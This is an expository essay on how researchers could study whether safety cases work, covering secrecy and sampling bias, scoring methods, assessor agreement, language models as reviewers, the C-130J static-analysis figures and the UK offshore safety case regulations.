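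The public also has an interest in keeping some safety cases secret, for security reasons. The safety case for a nuclear plant may show which combination of failures would release radioactive material, which a saboteur could use as instructions. This information stays dangerous for as long as the plant runs, whereas a trade secret loses its value as technology advances. Defect logs also raise privacy concerns, because they may name the engineers who made the mistakes. If outsiders could read the logs, some engineers might fix their errors without recording them.

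Secrecy limits what researchers know about even the most established techniques. DO-178C requires MC/DC testing, a thorough check of a program's decisions, for the most critical aircraft software. Companies have done this testing for decades and presumably have records of the faults it caught and missed. Yet Graydon and Holloway report that engineers disagree about how effective it is and that little public data exists.

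### What reaches the public

Many published safety cases are teaching examples, written to demonstrate a notation or a tool, so they are short, tidy and about a system that a reader can grasp in a few minutes. Nobody had to finish them by a deadline or get them past a regulator. A technique that works well on an example of 20 claims may fail on a real safety case of several hundred pages. Researchers who see only examples are also likely to think that safety cases are clearer and more logical than they are.

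Some organisations that favour disclosure, most of them public bodies, publish their safety cases. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, published the safety case for cutting the minimum vertical gap between high-flying aircraft from 2,000 feet to 1,000. In Britain, a company that wants the nuclear regulator to assess a new reactor design publishes its safety report during the assessment, after removing commercial secrets and details that could help an attacker. Authors who expect outsiders to read their work probably take more care over it, but they may also be less open about their doubts. The published cases also cover unusual projects, so a researcher can't learn much from them about how a small supplier argues that its pump controller is safe.

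Driverless vehicle companies have mostly published the framework of their safety cases and kept the evidence private. Waymo has described its approach, and Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, has published the list of claims its safety case has to support. Outsiders can check a framework for missing claims, such as one about roadworks or emergency vehicles, but they can't tell whether the company has good evidence for the claims it includes.

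Inquiries expose a few more safety cases, often in great detail. But an inquiry usually follows a disaster, so the safety cases it exposes are probably worse than average.

To see how much this can matter, imagine an industry with 1,000 safety cases, half of them good and half bad. Owners are more willing to publish good ones, and inquiries mostly uncover bad ones:

| | Good | Bad | Share that are good |
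|---|---|---|---|
| All safety cases | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Published by their owners | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| Exposed by inquiries | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| All that researchers can see | 31 | 14 | 69% |

The two biases skew the figure in opposite directions, but they would cancel out only by luck. Collecting more safety cases from the same sources wouldn't remove them. Researchers could correct the figure if they knew how likely good and bad cases were to become public, but to learn that, they would need to see the unpublished ones.

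A biased sample can still prove that something is possible. The Nimrod's safety case proves that a ministry can accept an unfinished case as complete, but we can't tell from it how often this happens. Leveson remarked that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect, but the unpublished ones could be better or worse. Wilkinson, who defended safety cases against her, presumably read many confidential ones as a regulator of North Sea platforms, but his readers can't check his impression of them.

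### Collecting real documents

Researchers can search for documents written for real decisions, ask organisations for copies and, where the law allows, make freedom of information requests, rather than wait for owners or inquiries to publish something. Risk assessments, which estimate how likely a system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, are a natural choice. Safety cases often rely on them, but many organisations that have never written a safety case also produce them.

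Even a small collection of safety cases could answer some useful questions, such as whether authors keep the size of a risk separate from the decision to accept it. For example, an analyst might estimate that a level crossing will kill someone once in 200 years and leave the railway's managers to decide whether that is tolerable. If the analyst also hints at the answer, the managers may mistake the analyst's opinion of what they should do for a neutral estimate.

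Researchers could also count how many reports that recommend actions discuss the options their authors rejected. If a report recommends warning lights at a crossing and doesn't mention a bridge, readers can't tell whether anyone considered a bridge or why they decided against it. However, the authors may have discussed several options in meetings and written down only the one they chose. The count would therefore be stronger evidence about what later readers can learn from the reports than about what the authors considered.

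A small collection would leave a wide margin of error. Suppose researchers checked 20 reports and found that two gave no verdict on whether the risk was acceptable. Even if the reports were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The sample is also unlikely to be random. Freedom of information laws mainly cover public bodies, which can often withhold commercial secrets and details that affect security. Organisations that hand over a report when a researcher asks probably have less to hide than those that refuse.

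Still, such a collection would be much better evidence about ordinary practice than teaching examples, because nobody would have written its safety cases to demonstrate a method to researchers.

A collection of real risk assessments would be more useful if the researchers who gathered it could share it. Whether an assessment hints that a risk is acceptable is partly a matter of judgement, and nobody else could check that judgement if the owners didn't let them read the assessments. Anyone who wanted to test a different idea on real assessments would also have to gather them again.

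### When the public version leaves something out

A company can also publish a document with the sensitive parts removed. This works well if the missing parts wouldn't have changed anyone's mind, but readers of the public version can't tell whether they would have. Occasionally an outsider sees the fuller version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk that its models might act against their developers' intentions. They did the review for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

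Anthropic used the same right much more heavily a few weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions, but readers can't check whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions.

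### Anonymous data and trusted brokers

Graydon and Holloway suggest that companies might release more data if researchers couldn't tell whose it was. A trusted broker would collect records from many companies, combine them, remove anything that identified a company, and pass the results to researchers under agreed conditions.

Similar arrangements already exist for other kinds of safety data. Since 1976, NASA has run a system that lets pilots, air traffic controllers and others report incidents in confidence. It removes their names before adding the reports to a public database. Oil companies have pooled their equipment failure records since the 1980s in a project called OREDA, which publishes combined failure rates for equipment such as pumps and valves. People will evidently share embarrassing information if they trust those who handle it. But these systems record incidents and equipment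 failures, and researchers would also need to know which assurance methods the developers had used.

Combining the data can also hide the answer. Suppose a method reduces faults in both simple and complex software, but companies use it mainly on complex software:

| | With the method | Without the method |
|---|---|---|
| Faults per 1,000 lines, simple software | 1 | 2 |
| Faults per 1,000 lines, complex software | 6 | 8 |
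| Share of the code that is complex | 80% | 20% |
| Faults per 1,000 lines, all software | 5.0 | 3.2 |

If the broker released only the bottom row, the method would seem to increase faults by 56%. The broker could avoid this by reporting simple and complex software separately, but each extra detail makes the companies easier to recognise. Few companies make large airliners, so a row for "flight controls, large airliners" would hardly be anonymous. To adjust for differences between companies, researchers need to know each company's size, products and past safety record, which are the details most likely to identify it. The broker could partly solve this problem by keeping the full data and running researchers' calculations for them, as long as it released results only for groups large enough to hide any one company.

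Even complete records may not be comparable. Graydon and Holloway point out that one company might record every defect while another records only those found after unit testing, in which programmers test each small part of a program separately. If both companies make 100 mistakes and catch 60 of them in unit testing, the first will record 100 defects and the second 40. A researcher could easily credit the difference to whatever method the second company used. Graydon and Holloway therefore want researchers to say in advance what data would be useful, so that companies can plan to collect it. They also want companies to say what data they have and on what terms they would release it. These steps would help with future projects, but they can't recover data on defects that programmers fixed years ago without recording them.

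### Working inside companies

Researchers can also go to where the documents are kept instead of asking for copies. For the thesis *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, Mohamad (2023) worked with Volvo and Volvo Cars as industrial partners. Security cases argue that a system is acceptably protected against attack, and companies have much the same reasons to keep them private as they do safety cases.

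Mohamad found that companies mostly left individual teams to produce security evidence, with no common approach across the organisation. The main difficulties were organisational rather than technical. An outsider who read only the finished security case would probably have missed these difficulties, because a document can look orderly even if several teams had to hunt for the evidence behind it.

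Giving researchers access to a company doesn't make the evidence public. Mohamad developed a method for building security cases and illustrated it with an example from an industry standard, which readers can check. Mohamad also evaluated the method on industrial work with security experts at a car maker, described in the thesis only as prominent, and they judged it suitable for the company's development process. Readers have to take this judgement largely on trust. The experts were also judging whether the method fitted the company's way of working, which is easier to assess than whether it made the cars harder to attack.

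Many companies are reluctant to host studies, so the ones that let researchers in are unlikely to be typical. Praxis, which gave Pfleeger and Hatton its fault records for the air traffic system, had used formal methods on the project and had some reason to hope the results would look good. If a company can also block publication, the published studies will tend to be the ones it likes. Researchers can reduce this problem by agreeing with the company before they start that it may remove trade secrets but not block the findings.

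### Making publication compulsory

If a government required every company to publish its safety cases, companies could no longer choose which ones researchers see, and the sample would be close to complete. But people write differently when they know that journalists and lawyers will read the result. Engineers might move their doubts into emails and private files, which would make the published safety case less useful to the people who operate the system. The most dangerous plants would also have to remove the most information for security reasons, so researchers would still be judging redacted documents.

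Regulators could take the less drastic step of showing researchers a sample of the safety cases they already have. The British offshore regulator, for example, has a nearly complete collection for its industry because it has to accept a safety case for every production platform. It could pick 50 at random and let a few researchers read them under a confidentiality agreement, publishing only the overall results. Random selection would keep owners from influencing the sample, and the researchers could see passages that a public version would leave out. Everyone else would have to trust the researchers' scores, because they couldn't read the same documents to check.

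## Why the quality of a safety case is hard to score

Researchers who persuaded a regulator to show them 50 safety cases would still need a way to tell the good ones from the bad. Suppose a good safety case halves the rate of major accidents, a bad one does nothing, and one case in five is good. Researchers who treated them all alike would be trying to detect an average reduction of only 10%, which would take thousands of years even with data from 500 offshore installations. If they found no difference, supporters of safety cases could say that the cases studied must have been poor. To rule that out, researchers have to score the cases before they know which installations had accidents.

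### What to score

A score could measure how clear and complete the document is, how well its reasoning holds together, how strong the evidence is, or how much useful work the engineers did. A safety case can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. A consultant might write one for an airliner's brakes after the manufacturer has frozen the design. The document is clear, the logic holds and the tests are genuine, but writing it changes nothing. On another aircraft, the engineers might notice the danger of a brake fire early and fit temperature sensors, but leave a disorganised file that doesn't explain why they fitted them.

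Anyone who had only the documents would give the consultant the higher score, although the other team did more to prevent an accident. A regulator might reasonably agree with the score, because it is hard to approve an aircraft based on reasoning that nobody wrote down. What researchers should measure therefore depends on what they mean by a safety case "working". Measuring the engineers' work would also require interviews, meeting notes and records of design changes, which are even harder to get than the safety case.

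Experienced assessors also notice the gap between how good a safety case looks and how good it is. In a 2025 talk on whether AI would write better assurance cases, Bloomfield showed a slide with the question "Why did I prefer the 'worse' safety report?" Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases had led to a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. A score that rewarded thorough documentation could easily have risen as the paperwork grew.

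### Structured reviews

Reviewers can work through a fixed procedure instead of giving an overall impression. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, describe one that Tim Kelly set out in 2007 and that the standard for a popular safety case notation now uses. It has four stages:

1. Find the claims, the argument and the evidence in the document.
2. Check the structure for mistakes, such as a claim with nothing to support it.
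3. Check that the author has written enough for a reader to understand the argument.
4. Look for reasons to reject the argument.

Only the last stage deals directly with whether to believe the case. A reviewer may never reach that stage in a document of several hundred pages, because finding the argument can become what Kelly called "industrial archaeology". Tired reviewers may comment mainly on the presentation. Authors also tend to assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do, so a low score may partly reflect the reviewer's lack of knowledge. If researchers gave each stage equal weight, a tidy case with a bad argument could get three-quarters of the marks.

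### Counting fallacies

Counting errors of reasoning seems more objective. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) tried this on three published safety cases in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. One was Eurocontrol's case for reducing the vertical gap between aircraft, another concerned a Swiss plan to bury radioactive waste in clay, and the third was a preliminary case for all European airspace. Two reviewers read each case separately and marked the reasoning they thought was faulty.

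| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical gap | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The two reviewers reported similar totals for the vertical gap case, but only four of the 29 fallacies were on both lists. Much of the difference came from how they counted. The case used one weak inference 15 times. Reviewer B marked all 15, while Reviewer A marked the first few and ignored the rest. If we count that inference once, Reviewer A, who had the lower total, found 12 different faults and Reviewer B found four. Reviewer A also had more training in logic.

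Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to find as many fallacies as possible, not to test whether they agreed, so the reviewers might have agreed much more with clearer counting rules. They did agree that the radioactive waste case was the most convincing of the three. Rough rankings may therefore be more reliable than counts, although three cases are too few to tell.

A count also doesn't reflect how much each fallacy matters. The vertical gap case gave four reasons for believing the design of the pilots' training was valid, but only one was relevant. The other three do little harm if the training is good. In the airspace case, both reviewers noticed that the argument covered each region separately and left out handovers of aircraft between controllers. That omission could hide a real danger, but it adds no more to the count than an irrelevant sentence does.

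More recent work covers all kinds of objections, not just errors of logic. For example, a drone's safety case might claim that the battery has enough charge to complete the flight, and a reviewer might object that the battery monitor could be uncalibrated. Specialists call such objections "defeaters". *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts published defeaters into seven broad categories, including logical fallacies, problems with evidence and changes in operating conditions. The researchers searched 20 years of literature but ended up with only six safety arguments from ten papers, partly because so few cases are public.

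A catalogue like this can remind reviewers where to look, but the number of objections is a poor measure of a case's quality. A case that lists and answers 40 objections is probably better than one that lists none, but 40 unanswered objections may be a reason to reject a case. The number also depends on how hard the reviewers looked for them.

### Putting a number on confidence

Other researchers have tried to calculate how confident a safety case should make its readers. In Yamamoto's method, the simplest, a reviewer rates each piece of evidence on a five-point scale, and each claim gets the weighted average of the ratings beneath it, up to the top claim that the system is safe.

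Imagine a machine with 21 hazards of equal weight. The reviewer gives 5 to the evidence on 20 of them and 1 to the evidence on the last, because a test showed that the safeguard doesn't work. The rating for the top claim is:

(20 × 5 + 1) / 21 = 4.8

The machine gets a nearly perfect rating despite a known dangerous fault. If the engineers had described the 20 well-controlled hazards as one broad hazard, the same machine with the same evidence would get a rating of (5 + 1)/2 = 3.

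In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) found the same problems in more sophisticated methods. They collected 12 proposals from 15 papers. Five used Bayesian networks, which calculate the probability of a claim from the probabilities of the things it depends on. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or close relatives of it, which distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. Only Yamamoto's was based mainly on weighted averages.

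Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the example in each proposal, then changed the inputs to see whether the result still made sense. They kept the original rules and weights where they could, so that supporters couldn't easily accuse them of misusing the method.

One Dempster–Shafer method gave a system with 21 hazards a score of 0.801 out of 1 for how well the evidence supported its safety. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence for one hazard with almost worthless evidence, the score fell only to 0.765, which still counted as acceptable under the method. They then merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, and the score dropped to 0.079.

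When confidence that the engineers had found all the hazards was cut from 99.9% to 0.1%, one Bayesian method's confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. Another method gave marks for having different people write and check the list of hazards, and for including information on their competence in the file, so two incompetent engineers could get top marks if they worked separately and the file documented their incompetence.

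Graydon and Holloway found implausible results for nine of the 12 methods and could not properly test the other three. Two of those had no worked example that could be reproduced, and the third's example wasn't suited to a fair test.

The evidence in favour of the methods was thin. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged steps in arguments, and the method's results differed from their answers by about one category on a five-point scale. But the researchers had used the same students' answers to set up the method. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments of evidence more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. The experts had just watched a presentation about the method and may not have been able to tell.

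A method can fail in extreme cases and still do well in ordinary ones. Graydon and Holloway accept this but say that a method's supporters would have to show that it does well in ordinary cases, using experiments or historical studies. Researchers also need less from a score than regulators do. A regulator who relies on a misleading score might approve a dangerous reactor, whereas a researcher studying 200 safety cases can accept some inaccurate scores if the better cases usually score higher. The published examples don't show that the methods meet even this lower standard.

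Effort is another obstacle. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* The interviewees gave the extra work as one of their main reasons for not using formal confidence methods. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated that assessing confidence in a case with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence would take 13 hours with Certus, a method they had developed themselves, 14 with a Bayesian method and 26 with a Dempster–Shafer method.

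These figures are estimates from a model, not measured review times. They are based on an average of five minutes to rate each piece of evidence, and these ratings take up 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. If each piece took an hour instead, as reading a test report properly might, the total would rise to about 134 hours. A study of 200 cases would then need more than a dozen people working full time for a year.

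### How far assessors agree

A score is of little use to researchers if it depends mainly on who did the scoring. The share of cases on which two assessors agree can be misleading, because assessors who give almost everything a high mark will often agree by chance. Researchers usually correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

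A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reports kappa for two experts who rated a language model's objections to two safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. The experts marked each objection from 0 to 2 for how well it explained what was wrong, where in the case the problem was, and why it mattered.

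For the "why" part of the 75 cruise control objections, the two experts gave the same mark 42 times, or 56%. But one gave the top mark to 55 objections and the other to 50. If they had assigned marks at random in those proportions, they would have agreed about 57% of the time. Kappa was therefore (0.56 − 0.57)/(1 − 0.57), or about −0.02. The highest kappa for any part of either case was 0.44.

When most items deserve the same mark, kappa can be low even if assessors mostly agree, because the items differ little in quality. The experts may have been right that most of the objections were good. But whatever the reason for a kappa near zero, such marks can't help researchers rank the objections.

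Assessors agree more when the questions are narrower. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score 60% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Kappa, weighted to give partial credit for near misses, was 0.58. They disagreed mostly when a document described a control but no separate record showed that anyone enforced it. Assessors of safety cases face the same difficulty when a report describes an analysis but they can't see what the engineers did with it.

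Even one person's scores can vary. When the 31 students judged the same step in an argument twice, their two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 of a category. Researchers also can't safely borrow an agreement figure from an earlier study. *Benchmarking Kappa*, a paper on assessments of how companies develop software, notes that kappa has varied substantially even when the same assessors used the same method. None of these studies asked several regulators to judge the same complete safety case, though that comparison would matter most.

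Discussion can make reviewers' scores more consistent. Kitchenham, Sjoberg and colleagues (2010) asked eight reviewers to score four papers on software engineering experiments with a nine-question checklist. Agreement was poor when reviewers worked alone and much better when they scored together. Four reviewers in two pairs gave more reliable results than eight working alone. The total score was also more reliable than the answer to any one question or a simple overall mark.

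Agreement between assessors doesn't show that their judgment is accurate, because they can talk each other into the same mistake. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, observe that using experts and combining several of their opinions both make people more confident in a safety analysis, and ask when that confidence is justified. Graydon and Holloway give the extreme example of a method that always reports "medium confidence", which would be perfectly repeatable but provide no information.

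### What noisy scores cost

Random errors in scoring make a real relationship look weaker. Suppose researchers want to know whether better safety cases go with better safety records. The correlation they should expect to see is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the quality score × reliability of the safety measure)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in a measure that comes from real differences rather than error. Kappa is a different measure, but scores on which assessors barely agree won't be reliable. If the true correlation is 0.4 and both measures have a reliability of 0.5, the researchers should expect to see a correlation of 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.2.

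Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of safety cases they need. At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, the numbers are:

| Reliability of quality score | Reliability of safety measure | Expected correlation | Safety cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.40 | about 47 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | about 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | about 194 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.13 | about 490 |

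Averaging scores from several assessors can reduce some of the noise. If one assessor's scores have a reliability of 0.5, the average of four has a reliability of 0.8, as long as their errors are independent. The study then needs about 120 safety cases instead of 194. The number of readings rises from 194 to about 480, but extra assessors may be much easier to find than another 74 confidential documents.

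Better scoring can't make the safety measure more reliable, though. Major accidents are so rare that the reliability of a platform's accident record could be far below 0.5.

Statisticians can divide the observed correlation by the square root in the formula to estimate the true one, but this also magnifies the uncertainty. The correction doesn't work if the errors aren't random. For example, assessors who know that a platform exploded may mark its safety case down, which would make the correlation look stronger than it is.

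### Language models as reviewers

Automated review could cut the cost of scoring hundreds of cases. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues proposed it in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2016) because manual reviews need expensive experts. In 2025, Yu and colleagues had four language models review four published assurance cases using Kelly's four stages. They varied the instructions and repeated the runs, collecting 960 reviews in total.

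The models all gave average marks near the middle of a five-point scale, but they disagreed a lot about individual cases. A version of kappa for more than two raters ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was below zero in nine of 12 comparisons. With only four cases, these figures are very uncertain, but they give no sign that the models were measuring the same thing.

Some of the models' reviews were useful. One pointed out that the safety case for a painkiller pump gave no evidence for its claim to have dealt with overdoses. Others referred to nonexistent parts of an argument. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now far behind the best ones, so a new study would probably find fewer such mistakes.

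Yu and colleagues point out that there is no public set of safety cases with reliable reviews to compare a model's reviews with. A better model wouldn't solve this problem. They had one person rate how informative, coherent and useful all 960 reviews were. Such ratings can show that a review reads well, but not that it separates good safety cases from bad ones.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program on the objections that both of their experts had rated the same way. It agreed with the individual experts more closely than they had agreed with each other. This improves consistency, but the training left out the objections that divided the experts, which are probably the hardest to judge. The program could also have learned any mistakes the experts shared.

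### Could the case have come out negative?

Another approach is to ask whether the people who wrote and reviewed a safety case could have reached the opposite conclusion. Rae and Alexander's *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017) uses "probative blindness" for safety activities that make people confident even when they shouldn't be ("probative" is a legal term for evidence that helps to prove something). They find examples in past accidents and everyday safety work.

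Suppose 80% of systems are safe enough to use, and reviewers accept 99% of those. If they also accept 95% of the unsafe ones, acceptance raises the probability that a system is safe from 80% to 81%. If they accept only 10% of the unsafe ones, acceptance raises it to 98%. The accepted safety cases might look equally good in both situations, in which case even careful reading would not reveal the difference.

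To judge the quality of a safety case, researchers could check whether the engineers decided before a test what result would count as a failure, whether anyone had the authority to delay the system, and whether an unwelcome finding had ever changed the design. Assessors would probably agree on these questions more often than on whether an argument is "compelling", because many of the answers are in dated records. The Nimrod's safety case, which the ministry accepted with many hazards still open, would have done badly on these questions.

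This test is better at exposing worthless safety cases than at ranking the rest. A good team with a safe design may never get a bad result, so its records could look much like those of a team that made no real effort to find problems. Even a test that many designs would fail can miss the danger. A strict stopping test for the airliner's brakes, for example, wouldn't reveal a risk of fire after the aircraft had stopped.

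### Writing to the score

Any of these measures would become less useful if companies knew that approval depended on it. The easiest way to reduce the number of fallacies in a safety case is to delete some of the reasoning. A company could also set pass marks so lenient that any system would meet them, or record a few trivial design changes to show that it acts on its findings.

Detailed records make cheating harder but not impossible. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) warns that poor documentation of objections lets people game audits and give a false impression of confidence. It proposes a standard card for each objection, based on 16 criteria such as who contributed to it, why the team dismissed it and what risk remains. The cards would help an honest reviewer follow the discussion, but a company could still fill in dozens of them perfectly for trivial objections and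 leave out the serious one. Nobody has yet tested the cards on a large group of users.

Researchers can avoid much of this by scoring safety cases that companies wrote before the scoring rules existed. Regulators can't, because companies need to know what approval requires. Automation could make the problem worse. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) quotes an FAA roadmap that suggests AI could generate certification documents, and sets out to check whether there was "any science behind the buzz". If regulators also used a language model to review those documents, a company could run a similar model on its own drafts and keep rewriting a weak safety case until the score went up, without doing any more testing.

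## Designs that compare accident and defect records

Instead of scoring safety cases, researchers can compare the accident and defect records of systems built with and without a method. These records come from real projects, so nobody can dismiss them as the product of an artificial exercise, but it is hard to establish why two sets of records differ. A plain comparison of defect counts leaves the most room for explanations other than the method, and a randomized trial leaves the least.

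### Stricter levels and dangerous faults

Most software safety standards sort programs into integrity levels and require more work on the programs that could do more harm. If the extra work is worth doing, software built to a stricter level should have fewer dangerous faults. McDermid (2001) asked how much evidence there was for this, and returned to the question at the NASA researchers' 2014 workshop. *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (McDermid, 2014) accepts that nobody can link a standard directly to accidents, and proposes testing whether higher levels remove more uncertainty than lower ones.

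Researchers would first write out what each level is supposed to establish and the reasons to doubt it. For example, tests may show that a program meets its safety requirements, but an error the tests didn't trigger could still crash it. A level that requires a tool to search the code for such errors arguably leaves less doubt than one that relies on human reviewers, although the tool may have faults too. McDermid suggests three ways to check whether doubt shrinks from level to level: a review by experts, an experiment (perhaps with students), and a study of company data. Each is harder than the one before, and the review would show whether the other two are worth doing. McDermid suspects that EN 50128, a European standard for railway software, would fail because of how it states its requirements.

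In the version that Graydon and Holloway describe using company data, researchers would count the dangerous faults in bug, incident and accident reports to see whether they are less common at higher levels. If all the software came from one aircraft, differences between industries, regulators and aircraft types would not affect the comparison, but the programs would still differ. The most dangerous functions may get the best engineers, which would make the higher levels look more effective than they are, but those functions may also be the hardest to write, which would make the higher levels look less effective.

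The result also depends on which levels are compared. According to Rushby and colleagues, DO-178C has 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at Level B, 62 at Level C and 26 at Level D. A comparison of Levels A and B mostly tests the two extra objectives, and could find no difference even if the other 69 were very effective. Levels C and D differ by 36 objectives, but Level D software by definition can't do much harm, so researchers would have to count all faults rather than just dangerous ones.

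### The Hercules data

The best-known figures of this kind come from the C-130J Hercules, a military transport aircraft made by Lockheed. Its software was being developed to DO-178B in the mid-1990s when the UK Ministry of Defence, the first customer, asked for an additional check called static analysis, in which engineers use tools to examine a program without running it. German (2003), in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, published the number of anomalies per thousand lines of code:

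| Language | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 |
| PLM | – | 20 | – |
| Lucol | – | 12.5 | – |
| SPARK | – | 4 | – |

The best figures for C and Ada are for automatically generated code. German found no significant difference between software at DO-178B Level A, which requires MC/DC testing (a thorough check of a program's decisions), and Level B, which doesn't. German concluded that even the most extensive testing does not remove the anomalies that static analysis finds, and that developers of safety-critical software should avoid C.

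The article doesn't name the aircraft beside its figures. Daniels (2014) identified it in *OpenSSL Bug*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, and explained how the figures came about. Daniels had led one of the teams at Lloyd's Register, which analysed about half the software. The project was behind schedule, so suppliers handed over many programs before they had finished checking them. Nobody knows how many of the anomalies the normal DO-178B process would have caught later. The figures therefore can't show how good software is after that process, or whether MC/DC testing improves it.

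Daniels had personally analysed the program with 500 anomalies per thousand lines. Its code didn't match its design, and its design didn't match its requirements. *Thorough Test Suite?* (Daniels, 2019) explains that the supplier had never written safety-critical software before and had given the job to a single contractor. The approval authorities' representative rejected the program, and Lockheed bought a replacement from another company. The process therefore worked in this case, but the program still appears in the table as the worst result for C.

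The analysts also counted everything from faults that could destroy the aircraft to spelling mistakes in documents. German reports that about 1% of the anomalies had safety implications, but doesn't break that figure down by level or language. A 50,000-line program with the average rate for Ada would have 1,250 anomalies, of which perhaps 12 would matter for safety. McDermid's question is about the anomalies that matter for safety, which could be more or less common at Level A even if the total were the same.

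The language comparison is a little stronger, because the differences are large and German's ranking agrees with what many engineers would expect. But anomaly rates varied even more between suppliers than between languages, and the best C programs had fewer anomalies than the worst Ada ones. The SPARK figure comes from one program, the mission computer. Its developers had also specified it mathematically and proved some of its properties, so the low rate could be due to the language, the specification, the proofs or the team.

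Daniels was writing from memory about two decades later and accepts that some of the software may have been through the full process. Even so, the objections are specific, and Daniels did the work. Martyn Thomas, a founder of Praxis, replied on the mailing list that the article had "certainly misled" him.

*The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) proposes verifying the same program to several levels. One team would verify an open-source program such as OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, to Level D. A second team would verify it to Level C, then do the additional work for Level B and finally Level A, recording the effort and the defects found at each stage. Using one public program removes the differences between programs and avoids the problem of secrecy. The second team's results would show what each step adds to the one before. However, the comparison between Levels D and C, the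 widest gap in the standard, would also reflect differences between the two teams. The experiment would also miss any effect that the stricter levels have on how people write software in the first place.

### Before and after Piper Alpha

Researchers can avoid comparing different firms by studying the same firms before and after a rule change. Britain's offshore industry is the obvious example. Its safety case regulations took effect in May 1993, and after November 1995 nobody could legally operate an installation without an accepted safety case.

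The regulator, HSE, evaluated the change before the transition was over. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports "a substantial reduction in risk" of about 70%. The figure comes from operators' estimates in 13 safety cases, not from accident records. The operators had estimated the risk of death before and after the improvements they planned. HSE added the estimates together, and the total fell from 4 deaths a year to 1.19, though some of the improvements had not yet been made.

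Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. Based on HSE's figures, the fall on the other ten installations was a little over half. No improvement was expected on the installation with the highest risk per person, a small one that is normally unmanned.

The starting figure also looks too high. The 13 installations had about 8% of the offshore workforce, so four deaths a year on them would mean about 50 across the industry if they were typical. That is a Piper Alpha every three or four years, far more than British waters had seen. Either these installations were unusually dangerous or their operators had overestimated the risk. HSE argues that many such errors cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, which is true if every estimate is too high by the same proportion. But an operator that overestimated the danger from one pipe, and then moved the pipe, would also overestimate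 the benefit of moving it.

HSE called the 70% a "potential" reduction with several causes. Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* repeated the figure without those qualifications, reporting that the evaluation had estimated that risk "had been reduced by about 70% through the safety case regime".

The evaluation has better evidence that the regulator got operators to change particular installations. After questions from HSE, one operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and others improved fire protection on the routes to lifeboats. HSE accepted all 225 safety cases for existing installations that it had assessed by the end of November 1995, but a count of refusals leaves out cases that owners withdrew. The owner of one drilling rig withdrew its case after HSE found that the case had not shown the risks to be tolerable,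 and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

### What else changed

Actual accident counts would be better evidence than operators' predictions, but the first problem with them is that Britain made many other changes after Piper Alpha besides requiring safety cases. It ordered operators to fit emergency valves to pipelines, gave workers' safety representatives new powers, moved offshore safety to a different regulator and wrote new rules on fires and explosions. Researchers at Aberdeen University, working for HSE, estimated that by the end of 1995 the industry had spent £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion on changes linked to the disaster and the Cullen inquiry. They attributed only about half of this to the safety case regulations, and companies told them that the spending was difficult to divide.

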